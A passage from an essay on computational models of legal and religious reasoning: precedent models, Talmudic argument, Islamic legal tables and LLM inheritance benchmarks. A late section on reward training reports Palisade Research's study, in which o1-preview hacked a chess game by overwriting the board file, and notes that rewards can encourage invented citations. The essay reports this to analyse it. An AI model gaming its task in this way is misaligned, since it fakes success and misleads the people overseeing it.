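- **Rebutting.** The company plays down the missing agreement. The agreement mattered because it gave the defendant notice that the secret was confidential, and the partner knew that anyway. The company also distinguishes the counterexample, in which anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart.

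The hierarchy makes the first part of the rebuttal possible, because signing an agreement and knowing about the confidentiality both support the same broader concern. But the exchange ends without a verdict. Both sides have made proper arguments, and the program doesn't determine whether the earlier cases leave the judge any choice.

### How a precedent constrains

The philosopher John Horty's "reason model", which builds on work by the legal theorist Grant Lamond, describes precisely how precedents constrain later courts. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) sets out the definitions. A precedent consists of the factors present in the case, the outcome, and the reason, which is the factors the court said it relied on. The decision shows that the court gave its reason priority over every combination of the losing side's factors in that case.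 A later court may decide however it likes, as long as the priorities it creates don't contradict those already established.

One of Mullins's examples, with an extra factor (p2), shows how this works. Passengers are suing airlines for discrimination because the airlines refused to let their animals on board. Three factors favour the passenger and one favours the airline:

- p1: the animal was on a leash or in a cage
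- p2: the passenger had told the airline in advance
- p3: the animal was an assistance animal
- d1: the animal was a safety or hygiene risk

In the precedent, a passenger who had told the airline in advance brought a crocodile in a cage. The factors were p1, p2 and d1, and the court decided for the airline because of d1. Writing "<" for "has lower priority than", the decision established that

{p1} < {d1}, {p2} < {d1} and {p1, p2} < {d1}.

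In the next case, a passenger has a dangerous snake in a cage and told nobody, so the factors are p1 and d1. The court could decide for her only on the basis of p1, the one reason on her side. That would mean {d1} < {p1}, which contradicts the precedent, so the airline must win.

The third animal is a leashed assistance dog that poses a hygiene risk, so the factors are p1, p3 and d1. The court could decide for the airline because of d1. No court has yet compared d1 with p3, so the court could also decide for the passenger because of p3, which would establish {d1} < {p3}. But the precedent rules out deciding for her because of the leash alone.

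Suppose the passenger wins because of p3. The table shows what the two decisions settle for any animal that is a risk.

| Factors present besides d1 | After the crocodile | After the dog |
|---|---|---|
| p1, p2 or both, without p3 | Airline must win | Airline must win |
| p3, with or without the others | Open | Passenger must win |

Two decisions have settled every dispute that these four factors can describe, but a new factor can reopen the argument. If the passenger in the next seat has a severe allergy to dogs, a court could give that priority over p3 without contradicting either decision. Horty (2015), in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, argues that courts are best seen as building a shared ordering of reasons case by case, rather than as making and changing rules. This is close to MacIntyre's picture of a tradition, though he also expects its members to find that some earlier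 priorities were mistakes.

A program doesn't need to list all these priorities. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* gives simple tests based on the differences between two cases. In this model, a precedent forces the same outcome when the new case contains every factor in the precedent's reason and adds no factor favoring the side that lost the precedent, which a program can check in a few lines of code.

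The wording of the reason affects what the precedent covers. If the court had relied on p1 and p3 together, the precedent would not cover an assistance dog without a leash. Under a rival account, the "result model", only the facts and the outcome matter, and a precedent binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side. An unleashed assistance dog would be a weaker case for the passenger, so the later court could decide it either way, whatever reasons the earlier court had given.

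Mullins considers courts that avoid a precedent by reinterpreting it. The crocodile was also a wild animal, though the court didn't mention this in its reason. A later court deciding a case about a caged cat that poses a hygiene risk might say that the earlier decision depended on both the risk and the wildness, and so doesn't cover cats. Mullins proves that if courts can do this without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model, and the reasons courts state no longer constrain later decisions. He defends the reason model by treating such reinterpretation as a restricted form of overruling, subject to further constraints.

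The problem is likely to be worse in a religious tradition, whose members repair it partly by reinterpreting its authorities. A system that treated every stated reason as final would be stricter than most traditions, but if it allowed any reinterpretation, the scholars' reasons would have no effect.

The reason model also assumes that the existing precedents are consistent, and real ones often aren't. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which two precedents require opposite outcomes in a third case, and resolves such conflicts by the dates of the decisions and the rank of the courts. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) allows a program to discard a case whose court ignored a binding precedent. These rules suit a legal system with a clear hierarchy of courts. A designer working on Jewish or Islamic law will find respected authorities who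 disagree and no higher court to choose between them, so it would be safer to keep every ruling and record which schools accept it.

### Cases as evidence for a theory

The reason model includes only the priorities that courts have already set. Lawyers often go further and propose a theory that explains the past decisions and extends to new ones. Bench-Capon and the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor modelled this in 2003, using three old cases about wild animals. In each, someone was pursuing animals but had not yet caught them when a rival interfered.

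| Case | The pursuer | The rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Keeble v Hickeringill* (England, 1707) | Lured ducks to a pond on his own land, for a living | Fired guns to frighten them away | Pursuer |
| *Pierson v Post* (New York, 1805) | Hunted a fox on open land, for sport | Killed the fox and took it | Rival |
| *Young v Hitchens* (England, 1844) | Had nearly closed his net around some fish in the sea, for a living | Fished for a living too, and took them through the gap | Rival |

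Two theories fit all three decisions. On the livelihood theory, a pursuer without possession wins if he is earning his living and his rival isn't. On the land theory, he wins if he is on his own land. Suppose a fisherman has nearly closed his net in the open sea, and a man in a pleasure boat scares the fish away for fun. The fisherman wins on the livelihood theory and loses on the land theory. Like the two explanations of Hillel's count, the two theories can give the same result in every case so far and still be different reasons for it.

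In Bench-Capon and Sartor's account, each side constructs a theory that favours it, and the other side answers with a better theory or another case. Theories can be compared by how many decisions they explain and how few arbitrary preferences they need. The theories also rest on values. The livelihood theory promotes productive work, the land theory protects property, and requiring possession keeps the law clear and discourages lawsuits. A ranking of these values can extend a theory to combinations of factors that no court has weighed. People can also argue about the ranking when the theories fit the cases equally well.

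A more recent case related to these concerns the baseball that Barry Bonds hit for his record 73rd home run in 2001. One fan, Alex Popov, had it in his glove when a crowd knocked him down, and another, Patrick Hayashi, picked it up. The judge ordered them to sell the ball and split the money. A model that allows only two outcomes can't represent that decision, and it would be similarly inadequate for Muslim jurists' five grades of action, which range from required to forbidden.

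### The Talmud's a fortiori argument

Religious law extends some rulings by a fortiori argument, which holds that if a weaker case has some legal effect, a stronger one must have it too. Abraham, Gabbay and Schild (2009), in *Analysis of the Talmudic Argumentum A Fortiori Inference Rule (Kal-Vachomer)*, represent such an argument as a table of ones and zeros with a blank cell. Their method fills the blank with a one or a zero, or leaves it undecided.

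The same three researchers work through a Talmudic example in *The Logical Hermeneutic Principles as the Cornerstones of Non-Deductive Inferences*. Jewish marriage has two stages, betrothal and marriage proper. A man can betroth a woman with money, but money doesn't complete a marriage. The wedding canopy does complete it, so Rav Huna argues that the canopy must also be able to bring about betrothal.

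| | Marriage | Betrothal |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0 | 1 |
| Canopy | 1 | ? |

The researchers suppose that hidden quantities, which they call microscopic parameters, explain the table. An act has some amount of each quantity, and a legal result requires some amount. They try both ways of filling the blank and prefer the one with the simpler explanation.

If the blank is 1, a single quantity can explain the table. Money has a strength of 1 and the canopy a strength of 2, while betrothal requires 1 and marriage requires 2. If the blank is 0, the table needs two quantities. With only one, marriage would have to require more than betrothal, because money can betroth but not marry, and also less, because the canopy can marry but not betroth. The simpler explanation favours 1, which agrees with Rav Huna.

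The other rabbis object that money can also redeem property that someone has dedicated to the Temple, which the canopy can't do.

| | Marriage | Betrothal | Redemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Canopy | 1 | ? | 0 |

Now the canopy is stronger than money for marriage and weaker for redemption. The table therefore needs two quantities whichever answer fills the blank, so counting quantities no longer gives a reason to prefer either answer. The full method also uses properties of the graphs that represent the tables. The objection shows that this argument fails to prove that the canopy can effect betrothal, but not that the canopy can't.

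The model also explains why the rabbis nearly always treat one such objection as enough to defeat an argument. Rav Huna's argument can mean that the canopy is a stronger act than money, or that betrothal is easier to effect than marriage. The example of redemption undermines only the claim about the canopy, so he could still have relied on the claim about betrothal. But if both versions of the argument depend on a single hidden quantity, evidence for a second quantity defeats them both.

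The result is elegant, but the researchers developed the model by working through this passage, so its fit to other passages is a better test. The model also can't determine which columns belong in the table. In the researchers' example, Ruthie likes jazz and hates fiction, and Esther hates jazz. By the same reasoning, Esther must hate fiction even more surely. The ones and zeros are identical to Rav Huna's, but the argument is silly because a taste for jazz has nothing to do with a taste for novels. The rabbis had already made that judgement of relevance when they compared money with the canopy. Later in the passage, they object that other methods of betrothal give a benefit that the canopy doesn't. The researchers have to treat this objection as a restriction on the hidden quantities, because it isn't a ruling that fits in a cell of the table.

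### Adding language models

Experts had to read every case to supply the factors for programs like CATO. Language models may reduce that work. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024), Gray and colleagues had a language model propose a list of factors, with definitions, from court opinions. With a little human help, the lists predicted outcomes moderately well, but not as well as the experts' factors. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) extracts the reasoning in judgments in a structured form, with a control for invented citations. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) applies language models to cases that nobody has broken down into factors.

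There is also evidence that models learn factors from ordinary training. Zhang (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 of CATO's factors inside three small, openly available models as they processed short legal narratives. Each factor was "linearly decodable" in every model, meaning that a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers could indicate whether the narrative contained it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to study a model's grasp of a tradition by examining its internals, but information can be present in a model without affecting its answers. Zhang also used passages written under controlled conditions and tested for factors that experts had already identified, so the method doesn't show whether a model would detect one that the experts had missed.

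Using factors well seems to be harder than detecting them. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tested models on the steps that CATO uses to distinguish cases. The models were good at spotting differences between two cases but much worse at judging which were significant, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Newer models may well do better. Law students also learn to list differences long before they can tell which ones a judge will care about.

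Other researchers leave the final calculation to a formal framework. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman and colleagues (2025) had a language model produce arguments for and against a claim and estimate the strength of each. A fixed procedure then calculated the verdict. The system was about as accurate as more direct ways of questioning the same models, with the advantage that a user can challenge an argument or its strength and see how the verdict changes. A member of a tradition could find exactly where she disagrees with such a system. The verdict would still depend on whether the model produced the right arguments, and Hal's case shows how much one missing argument can matter.

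### Disputes about the model itself

Each of these models depends on choices its designer has already made. Dung's needs the arguments and attacks, and Bench-Capon's also needs values and at least one ranking of them. The reason model needs a list of factors, the side each one favours, and a set of courts whose decisions count. The Talmudic table needs its rows and columns. Members of a tradition argue about all of these things, so a designer who fixes them settles part of the members' argument for them.

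The model can represent many of these disputes. People may disagree about whether a factor is present, such as whether a dog with muddy paws is a hygiene risk. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, extend the reason model so that precedents can constrain these intermediate decisions as well as the final outcome. People may also disagree about whether something is a factor at all. The guest at the Princeton dinner treated his family's thousand years of drinking wine as a point in their favour, while a jurist might give it no weight. Here too, a designer can run the case with each side's list of factors.

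Rankings of values can also become part of the argument. *AFRA* (2018) describes a framework in which an argument can attack an attack. Someone could attack argument 2's attack on argument 1 by saying that Carla can replace her insulin but nobody can replace Hal. The priority of life over property would then be a claim that others can dispute, rather than a setting the designer chose. Similarly, the objection that Nasir al-Din Tusi was a philosopher and not a jurist would attack every argument about wine that relies on his authority.

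Some disputes are about the method of reasoning. The Zahiris, for example, rejected analogical extension, which would rule out the reason model. A system that applies the reason model to Islamic law therefore builds in the other jurists' position from the start. It could stop using the model when representing the Zahiris, but would then need another account of how they argue.

Each addition to a model requires a further assumption. If people can argue about Tusi's authority, someone has to decide which objections count, and members could dispute that decision too. The models are still useful, because people in a tradition also leave most things settled while they argue about one. But the designer should keep such choices where members can find and change them.

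These models have more difficulty representing a consideration that nobody has raised yet. Someone listing factors from earlier rulings on synagogue ceremonies might well have left out the hurt to girls that Yechiel Weinberg cited in defending the bat mitzvah. Once Weinberg had recognized that hurt as a reason, it could be added to the list in one line, and a program could then work out which old cases it affects and which new ones it leaves open.

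## Turning a chapter of Islamic law into a table of rulings

Classical Muslim jurists had their own procedure, analogical extension (*qiyās*), for finding the consideration behind a ruling and applying it to new cases. The jurist identifies the feature of a settled case on which its ruling depends, called the operative reason (*'illah*). For example, scripture forbids wine, and jurists who take the operative reason to be intoxication forbid whisky too. An operative reason is usually more specific than a purpose. The ban on wine may exist to protect people's minds, but it is much easier to check whether a drink intoxicates.

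*Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Şabr wa al-Taqsim* (Abdelwahab, 2026) turns part of this procedure into an algorithm that finds candidate operative reasons in a table of verdicts. The paper's proofs about the algorithm are correct, but someone has to fill in the table first, and jurists often disagree about what belongs in it.

### Six commodities

The standard example is a hadith, a report of Muhammad's words, about gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt. In the translation given in *An Economic Explication of the Prohibition of Ribā in Classical Islamic Jurisprudence* (El-Gamal, 2001), people may exchange any of these for the same thing only in equal amounts and hand to hand, and "any increase is Ribā". *Ribā* literally means "increase", though translators often use "usury". In another report, Muhammad's companion Bilāl traded two measures of poor dates for one of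 good dates. Muhammad told him that this was *ribā*, and that he should sell the poor dates and buy the good ones with the money.

The hadith doesn't mention rice, iron or banknotes. Whether the rule covers them depends on the operative reason, and the schools of law disagree about what it is. El-Gamal and Nomani, in *The Interpretative Debate of the Classical Islamic Jurists on Riba (Usury)*, report these positions:

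- **Ẓāhirīs** reject analogical extension, so they apply the rule to the six commodities and nothing else.
- **Ḥanafīs** hold that the reason is sale by weight or volume. Many Shīʿī jurists agree.
- **Shāfiʿīs** give two reasons: gold and silver are currency, and the other four are food.
- **Mālikīs** give the same two reasons, but count only food that keeps.

The table applies these reasons to some other goods. In each case, someone trades a good on the spot for a larger quantity of the same good.

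| Goods | Ẓāhirī | Ḥanafī | Shāfiʿī | Mālikī |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice, sold by volume | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Iron, sold by weight | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fresh melons, sold by number | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Banknotes | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on what "currency" covers | Depends on what "currency" covers |

Mālik, who founded the Mālikī school, ruled on iron himself. He saw no harm in trading one pound of it for two on the spot, but he objected if one side delivered later. Banknotes are harder to classify. People count them, and Nomani notes that the Ḥanafī reason doesn't cover goods sold by number. If "currency" means whatever people use as money, the Shāfiʿī and Mālikī reason covers banknotes. El-Gamal, however, describes those schools as limiting this part of the rule to gold and silver, which would exclude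 banknotes too. The table shows only what each reason implies when applied mechanically, and a modern jurist of any school might well add further arguments.

### Eliminating candidates

One classical way to find an operative reason is *al-sabr wa al-taqsīm*, which Abdelwahab translates as "Examination and Division". The jurist lists every feature that might be the reason, then strikes out those that fail.

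El-Gamal's footnotes list some rejected explanations of the rule on the six commodities, taken from the thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawī. Ibn Kaysān thought the rule was a kindness, meant to stop people from charging each other an increase. Al-Nawawī objected that this would also rule out ordinary profit and unequal trades between different goods, both of which the law allows. Another jurist, al-Ḥasan, proposed that the rule forbids trading things of unequal value. His critics replied that the texts let people exchange different goods in different quantities.

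Elimination removes reasons that conflict with settled cases, but it leaves both "sold by weight or volume" and "food or currency", because each fits all six commodities. Looking at the six again won't resolve this, which is the same difficulty as Kripke's problem with plus and quus. The jurists therefore had to use other kinds of argument. Ḥanafīs, for instance, complained that "food" was too broad a category for practical judgements.

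Ibn Rushd, the twelfth-century philosopher known in Europe as Averroes, argued from the purpose of the rule, which he took to be preventing serious injustice in trade. He thought a just exchange is as nearly equal as possible. When people trade a horse for clothes, they can compare market values, so a horse worth fifty should fetch ten garments worth five each. Goods that people weigh or measure are much more uniform, so an equal exchange means an equal quantity. Ibn Rushd was a Mālikī, but this argument led him to side with the Ḥanafīs.

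Other jurists also moved towards their opponents' positions. Nomani reports that the Shāfiʿī jurist al-Ghazālī came to recognise that ignoring differences in quality and use was impractical. One opinion in the later Ḥanbalī school combined the rival reasons and applied the rule to food that people weigh or measure. A designer who stored one operative reason per school would omit these views and have to treat Ibn Rushd's view as an error in the data.

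### From verdicts to rules

Abdelwahab's method applies to what he calls a closed chapter, a topic of law for which one school's texts supply a fixed and finite list of relevant concepts. It works as follows:

1. List the concepts as questions with yes-or-no answers. With *n* questions, there are 2ⁿ possible cases.
2. Have jurists of the school enter a verdict for every case.
3. Take every combination of answers, including those that leave some questions out, and check whether all the matching cases have the same verdict. If they do, the combination is a rule. Each question can be answered yes, answered no or left out, so there are 3ⁿ combinations to check.
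4. Delete any rule that contains a shorter rule with the same verdict.
5. Sort the remaining rules. Whatever appears in every permitting rule is a condition, and whatever else a permitting rule contains is a candidate operative reason. If a forbidding rule contains something more than the absence of these, that extra element is a preventative, which blocks a ruling that would otherwise apply.

His example is dry ablution (*tayammum*) in the Shāfiʿī school. Muslims normally wash with water before prayer, but in some circumstances they may use clean dust instead. The ruling depends on five questions. Is the person in a state of minor impurity? Is water available? Does the person have a valid excuse for not using it, such as illness? Has the time for the prayer begun? Is there suitable dust?

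Five yes-or-no questions give 2⁵ = 32 cases. In 28 of them, the person is already pure, the time has not begun or there is no suitable dust, so he may not use dry ablution. The other four differ only in whether there is water and whether the excuse applies.

| Water available? | Valid excuse? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Permitted |
| No | Yes | Permitted |
| Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Yes | No | Not permitted |

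The program now checks 3⁵ = 243 combinations. One of them is "impure, time begun, suitable dust, no water". It matches the top two rows, which both permit dry ablution, so it is a rule. Without "suitable dust", it would match four cases, two permitted and two not, so it would not be a rule. Adding "no excuse" gives the top row alone, which is also a rule, but the program deletes this longer rule because it contains the shorter one.

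Two permitting rules survive:

- impure, time begun, suitable dust, no water
- impure, time begun, suitable dust, valid excuse

Four forbidding rules also remain. They apply when the person is already pure, when the time has not begun, when there is no suitable dust, and when he has water and no excuse. The conditions are therefore impurity, time and dust, the candidate operative reasons are lack of water and having an excuse, and there are no preventatives.

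The program has reduced 32 verdicts to six rules that a jurist can check quickly. It also removes irrelevant features. If someone added a question about whether the person is travelling, and the answer never changed a verdict, travel would not appear in the final rules. Rules drawn from a collection of real cases could still include it, because most people who lacked water might also have been travelling.

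But the jurists could fill in the extra rows only if they already knew whether travel mattered. In classical practice, a jurist looks for the operative reason because he doesn't yet have a verdict on the new case. Here he must supply every verdict before the program can find the reason. If a Ḥanafī and a Shāfiʿī each filled in a table for *ribā*, they would enter different verdicts for iron, and the program would return "sold by weight or volume" for the Ḥanafī and "food or currency" for the Shāfiʿī. Comparing the results would show precisely where they disagree, and Abdelwahab recommends comparing schools this way, but it would not give either jurist a reason to change his mind. Abdelwahab accepts that the program can determine only what role a feature plays in the table, and that a jurist must judge whether the feature suits the law's objectives.

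### Permission to use dust is not purity

A large topic would need a very large table, so Abdelwahab splits it into smaller ones. The result of the purification table becomes a single yes-or-no question in the prayer table, and the result of the prayer table becomes a question in the pilgrimage table. In his example, the three tables have 32 + 16 + 8 = 56 rows, while a single table with all ten basic questions would have 1,024.

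The saving is real, but the first connection between the tables is wrong. Abdelwahab passes this formula to the prayer table as the answer to whether the worshipper is pure enough to pray:

impure **and** time begun **and** suitable dust **and** (no water **or** valid excuse)

Three people show what goes wrong. For each, the time for prayer has begun and there is dust nearby.

| Person | Formula's result | Pure enough to pray? |
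|---|---|---|
| Washed ten minutes ago and is still pure | No | Yes |
| Is impure, with water and no excuse | No | Not until he washes |
| Is impure, with no water | Yes | Not until he uses the dust |

The formula gives the right result only for the second man, and once he washes it is wrong for him too, because he is then in the same position as the first. Under this formula, nobody could pray after washing with water. Everyone it classifies as pure is impure, because impurity is one of its conditions.

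The jurists who filled in the table were considering whether a person may use dry ablution, and the 32 verdicts are fine as answers to that question. The prayer table, however, depends on whether he is already pure or has performed a valid dry ablution. To determine that, the list of facts would also have to include whether he has used the dust. Abdelwahab's design could accommodate a correction, because it allows one table to pass several results to another, such as separate results for water and dust.

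None of his theorems could have caught the mistake, because they prove only that the program extracts the right rules from a table, which it did. Any practising Muslim would notice the problem if shown the first row above. A designer who connects tables should therefore have practitioners try ordinary cases on the whole system, even if they have already approved each table. Otherwise, the wrong result for prayer would carry through to pilgrimage.

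### Inheritance

Abdelwahab (2026) argues in *Theoretical Foundations of Computational Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh)* that calculation is not foreign to religious law, because jurists' needs helped to create it. The word "algorithm" comes from the name of al-Khwārizmī, who wrote his book on algebra in Baghdad around 830. He explains in the introduction that the book is for the calculations people need in inheritance, legacies, partition, lawsuits and trade. About half of it solves legal problems, most importantly problems of inheritance. Abdelwahab concludes that the book is primarily a textbook of jurisprudence, and that formalising the law today continues an old practice.

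"First and foremost" is probably too strong, since the same introduction mentions surveying and digging canals. But the book is good evidence that some Islamic law has involved systematic calculation for almost twelve centuries. It is weaker evidence about other chapters of the law, because an inheritance problem ends in fractions that must add up to one, and nothing similar constrains a dispute about what counts as an excuse.

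To solve an inheritance case, a jurist works out which relatives are heirs, removes those whom closer relatives exclude, and assigns the fixed shares. If a woman leaves a husband, a mother and two full sisters, the husband's share is 1/2, the mother's is 1/6 and the sisters' is 2/3 between them, which adds up to 8/6 of the estate. Most jurists reduce all the shares in proportion, a step called *ʿawl*, so the husband gets 3/8, the mother 1/8 and the sisters 4/8. If the shares add up to less than the whole and no heir is entitled to the remainder, *radd* increases them in proportion. A mother with 1/6 and a daughter with 1/2 end up with 1/4 and 3/4.

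*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on such problems with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 answered over 90 per cent correctly, while ALLaM, Fanar, LLaMA and Mistral scored below 50 per cent. A model can pick the right option for bad reasons, so *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) introduced 12,500 Arabic cases in which models have to show each stage of the solution. The gap remained, with a commercial model scoring about 90 per cent and every open model tested scoring below 50.

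By June 2026, some open models could match commercial ones on these cases, but only after fine-tuning or when given solved cases for reference. *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 16 teams attempted 500 of these cases. The table gives some of the results, scored out of 1.

| Approach | Score |
|---|---|
| Small open model that looks up similar solved cases | 0.935 |
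| Commercial language model reads the question; ordinary code applies the rules | 0.931 |
| Smaller open model, fine-tuned on religious rulings and inheritance cases | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, with instructions only | 0.84 |

These scores include partial credit for each stage, so they are not percentages of cases solved. Newer models would probably do better. The winning team wrote a conventional program that generated and solved about 100,000 cases for the model to consult (Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues, 2026, *CVPD at QIAS 2026*). Without those cases, the same model had scored only 0.347 on a separate set of practice cases. The system's remaining errors were mostly in working out which relatives exclude which (42 per cent) and in fractions (31 per cent).

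The correct answers in the competition also came from a conventional program, an online inheritance calculator, so a perfect score would mean matching a tool that already exists. But the calculator needs someone to enter each relative in the right box. It therefore makes sense to have a language model read the question and ordinary code apply the law and do the arithmetic. The religious chatbot Fanar-Sadiq also divides the work this way.

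All of these cases follow the majority opinion among jurists. Twelver Shīʿīs reject *ʿawl*, so a system that correctly applied their law would lose marks. The organisers also left out pregnancies, missing persons, intersex heirs and families with several deaths, which they plan to add later. In such cases, the jurist can't simply list the surviving relatives and calculate their shares. If a son disappeared at sea six years ago, someone first has to decide whether he counts as alive.

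### When the list of concepts is too short

Under the closure theorem in Abdelwahab's paper on operative reasons, a chapter stays closed when a new case comes up if the existing concepts can represent that case. If the case needs a concept that is not on the list, the chapter was never closed, and jurists must reopen it and rebuild the model. Both parts follow almost immediately from his definition of a closed chapter, but the theorem is still useful because it identifies the assumption a designer needs to watch, which is that the listed concepts can represent any new case.

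It is hard to tell when that assumption has failed. Anyone can answer yes-or-no questions about any case, so the program will return a verdict even if the questions are the wrong ones. Suppose the questions in a table for *ribā* are whether the goods are gold or silver, whether they are food, and whether people sell them by weight or volume. For a banknote, all three answers are no, so the table permits trading one banknote for two, and the program reports no error. Somebody has to object that the table should also include whether the goods serve as money, as banknotes now do and gold coins once did.

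Jurists may also disagree about whether a concept is missing. A questioner asked IslamQA, a website that answers questions about Islamic law, whether the Mālikī rule that food must keep still applies now that large freezers can store every type of food. One possible answer is that fresh fruit now keeps, which changes an entry but not the list of concepts. Another is that the rule concerns food that keeps by drying, which means that "keeps" was two concepts. The theorem applies only after the jurists have settled which answer is right.

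Broad concepts make it easier to keep a chapter closed. Abdelwahab points out that endless situations can fall under "excuse", so a fixed rule can cover them all. But a jurist still has to decide whether a mild fever is an excuse, and the table only records his answer. The dry-ablution list includes only minor impurity, although Muslims may also use dust in place of the full bath required after sexual intercourse. This is not a mistake, because Abdelwahab presents the example as a reduced version of the chapter, but the program could not detect the omission.

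Much of the argument that MacIntyre describes therefore happens outside the program, when people decide how to describe a case, which verdict to enter and whether the list is complete. Many everyday questions don't need that argument. A traveller with no water and ten minutes left to pray wants the right answer quickly, and a good table can supply it.

People sometimes fix the rulings in a chapter of law deliberately. In the nineteenth century, Ottoman jurists under Ahmet Cevdet Pasha compiled the *Mecelle*, a civil code based mainly on Ḥanafī law. In *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı (2026) named their proposed legal AI system "Mecellem" after it. They explain in a footnote that the code left judges less room for interpretation, and that they want to do something similar for AI tools, whose answers vary with the assumptions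 of designers and users. But they also insist that law must be rebuilt in the context of each case, and the two aims are in tension. A fixed code lets litigants know where they stand. The Ottoman state had the authority to impose one, but a software company has no such authority over a religious tradition.

Reopening a chapter to add one question would double the dry-ablution table to 64 rows, and jurists would have to check whether each of the 32 old verdicts still holds for both answers. Checking is much easier if the designer has stored the school, the jurist's name and his reason with every verdict. The system should also let users report that none of the questions fits their case, and send those reports to the jurists who maintain the list.

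## Whether an AI system can learn a practice as an apprentice does

The jurists who maintain a table of rulings learned their judgement from other jurists, who corrected them for years. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an extract from *After Virtue*, MacIntyre shows how this sort of learning can begin. He imagines teaching chess to a bright seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth for playing once a week and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child plays to win, but as long as candy is the only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat if it will work.

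MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find reasons to play in the game itself, such as its particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. These are internal goods, which nobody can get by cheating, so a child who wants them and still cheats defeats his or her own purpose.

### Candy and reward

Developers train language models partly by reward. After a model has learned to predict text, they give it tasks such as programming problems, and it makes several attempts at each. An automatic check, or a second model trained on people's preferences, scores the attempts. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring attempts become more likely, and the cycle repeats many times.

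| | The child | The model | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earns the reward | Winning | Passing the check | Yes |
| Difficulty | MacIntyre keeps winning hard but possible | Developers prefer tasks that the model sometimes solves | Yes |
| Undetected cheating | Earns the same candy | Earns the same score | Yes |
| Motive | Already wants candy | Need not want the score, or have any information about it | No |
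| Effect of the reward | Gives the child a reason to play | Changes the model itself | No |
| Afterwards | May come to love the game and need no candy | Keeps whatever habits earned high scores | In part |

The child works out that cheating would bring more candy, but a model may find a trick that passes the check by chance, and training then makes the trick more likely, whether or not the model was aiming at a high score. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how this can lead to a system whose motives fit the reward too closely, including its errors. But a reward that only honest work can earn may build habits of honest work that can last after the scoring stops.

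Chess provides an example of each outcome. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game in 2017 by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results of those games. It became stronger than any human player, and grandmasters studied its games for new ideas. It couldn't cheat, because the program let it choose only legal moves.

In February 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program. It gave each model access to a computer's command line, which made it possible to cheat. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that some reasoning models, which developers train by reward to work through problems in writing before answering, tried to hack the game without any encouragement. In one run, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly.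 It then overwrote the file that recorded the position of the pieces, putting itself far ahead.

This doesn't prove that training by reward caused the cheating. The models were instructed only to win, and they are now long out of date. But any chess player would have understood that the instructions didn't permit editing the board. Religious law is more like the Palisade test than like AlphaZero's training, since no program rejects invalid steps in a legal argument the way one can reject illegal chess moves. If developers reward a system for answers that readers find convincing, it can get the reward by inventing a citation that nobody looks up.

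*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes scoring virtues separately instead of combining everything into one reward. A designer could then see when a system had given up some honesty to be more helpful. But the system would still be learning to earn rewards, like a child who gets candy for winning a game and stickers for playing it honestly.

*Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* comes closer to MacIntyre with the formula "promote x x-ingly". An agent that valued transparency in this way would try to become more transparent, but it wouldn't deceive anyone now to be more transparent later. Similarly, a player who wanted to advance good chess by playing good chess would have no reason to cheat. This is the right goal for training, but we can't tell from the moves alone whether training has achieved it. A child who plays fairly because the teacher is watching may make the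 same moves as one who loves the game. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) draws on Aristotle's version of this point, that a virtuous person and a merely self-controlled one can do the same thing from different dispositions, so it looks for ways to probe a system's internal dispositions as well as its behaviour.

### What a geshe's training supplies

A Tibetan Buddhist monk who wants to earn the geshe degree, the highest in the Geluk school, learns as an apprentice does, spending more than twenty years among people who already have the skills he is trying to acquire. Geshe Lodoe Sangpo, who studied at Ganden Jangtse Monastery in south India, describes the course in an interview, *Lessons from Buddhist ethics for AI* (Sangpo and Green, 2026).

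| Subject | Years |
|---|---|
| Logic and the theory of knowledge | About 3 |
| The perfection of wisdom (*Prajñāpāramitā*) | At least 6 or 7 |
| Middle Way philosophy (*Madhyamaka*) | At least 3 |
| Cosmology and the elements of the mind (*Abhidharma*) | 2 |
| Monastic discipline (*Vinaya*) | 2 to 3 |
| Examinations | 6 |

For much of this time, the student has to accept standards that he can't yet judge. MacIntyre's example is a newcomer to music, who will never learn to appreciate Bartók's last quartets unless he first admits that he can't judge them correctly. A young monk who argues about the colour of a conch is in much the same position, because he is years away from the philosophy that the exercise prepares him for. But his teachers want his deference to be temporary. In the three levels of study that Sangpo describes, the student first becomes well informed, then questions what he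 has learned until he is convinced of it, and finally makes it part of his daily life.

An apprentice debater's teachers and fellow students correct him constantly. In the courtyard, they object to a bad answer within seconds, so he learns which step was wrong and how a trained opponent would attack it. He learns far more this way than he would from a single score at the end of the debate.

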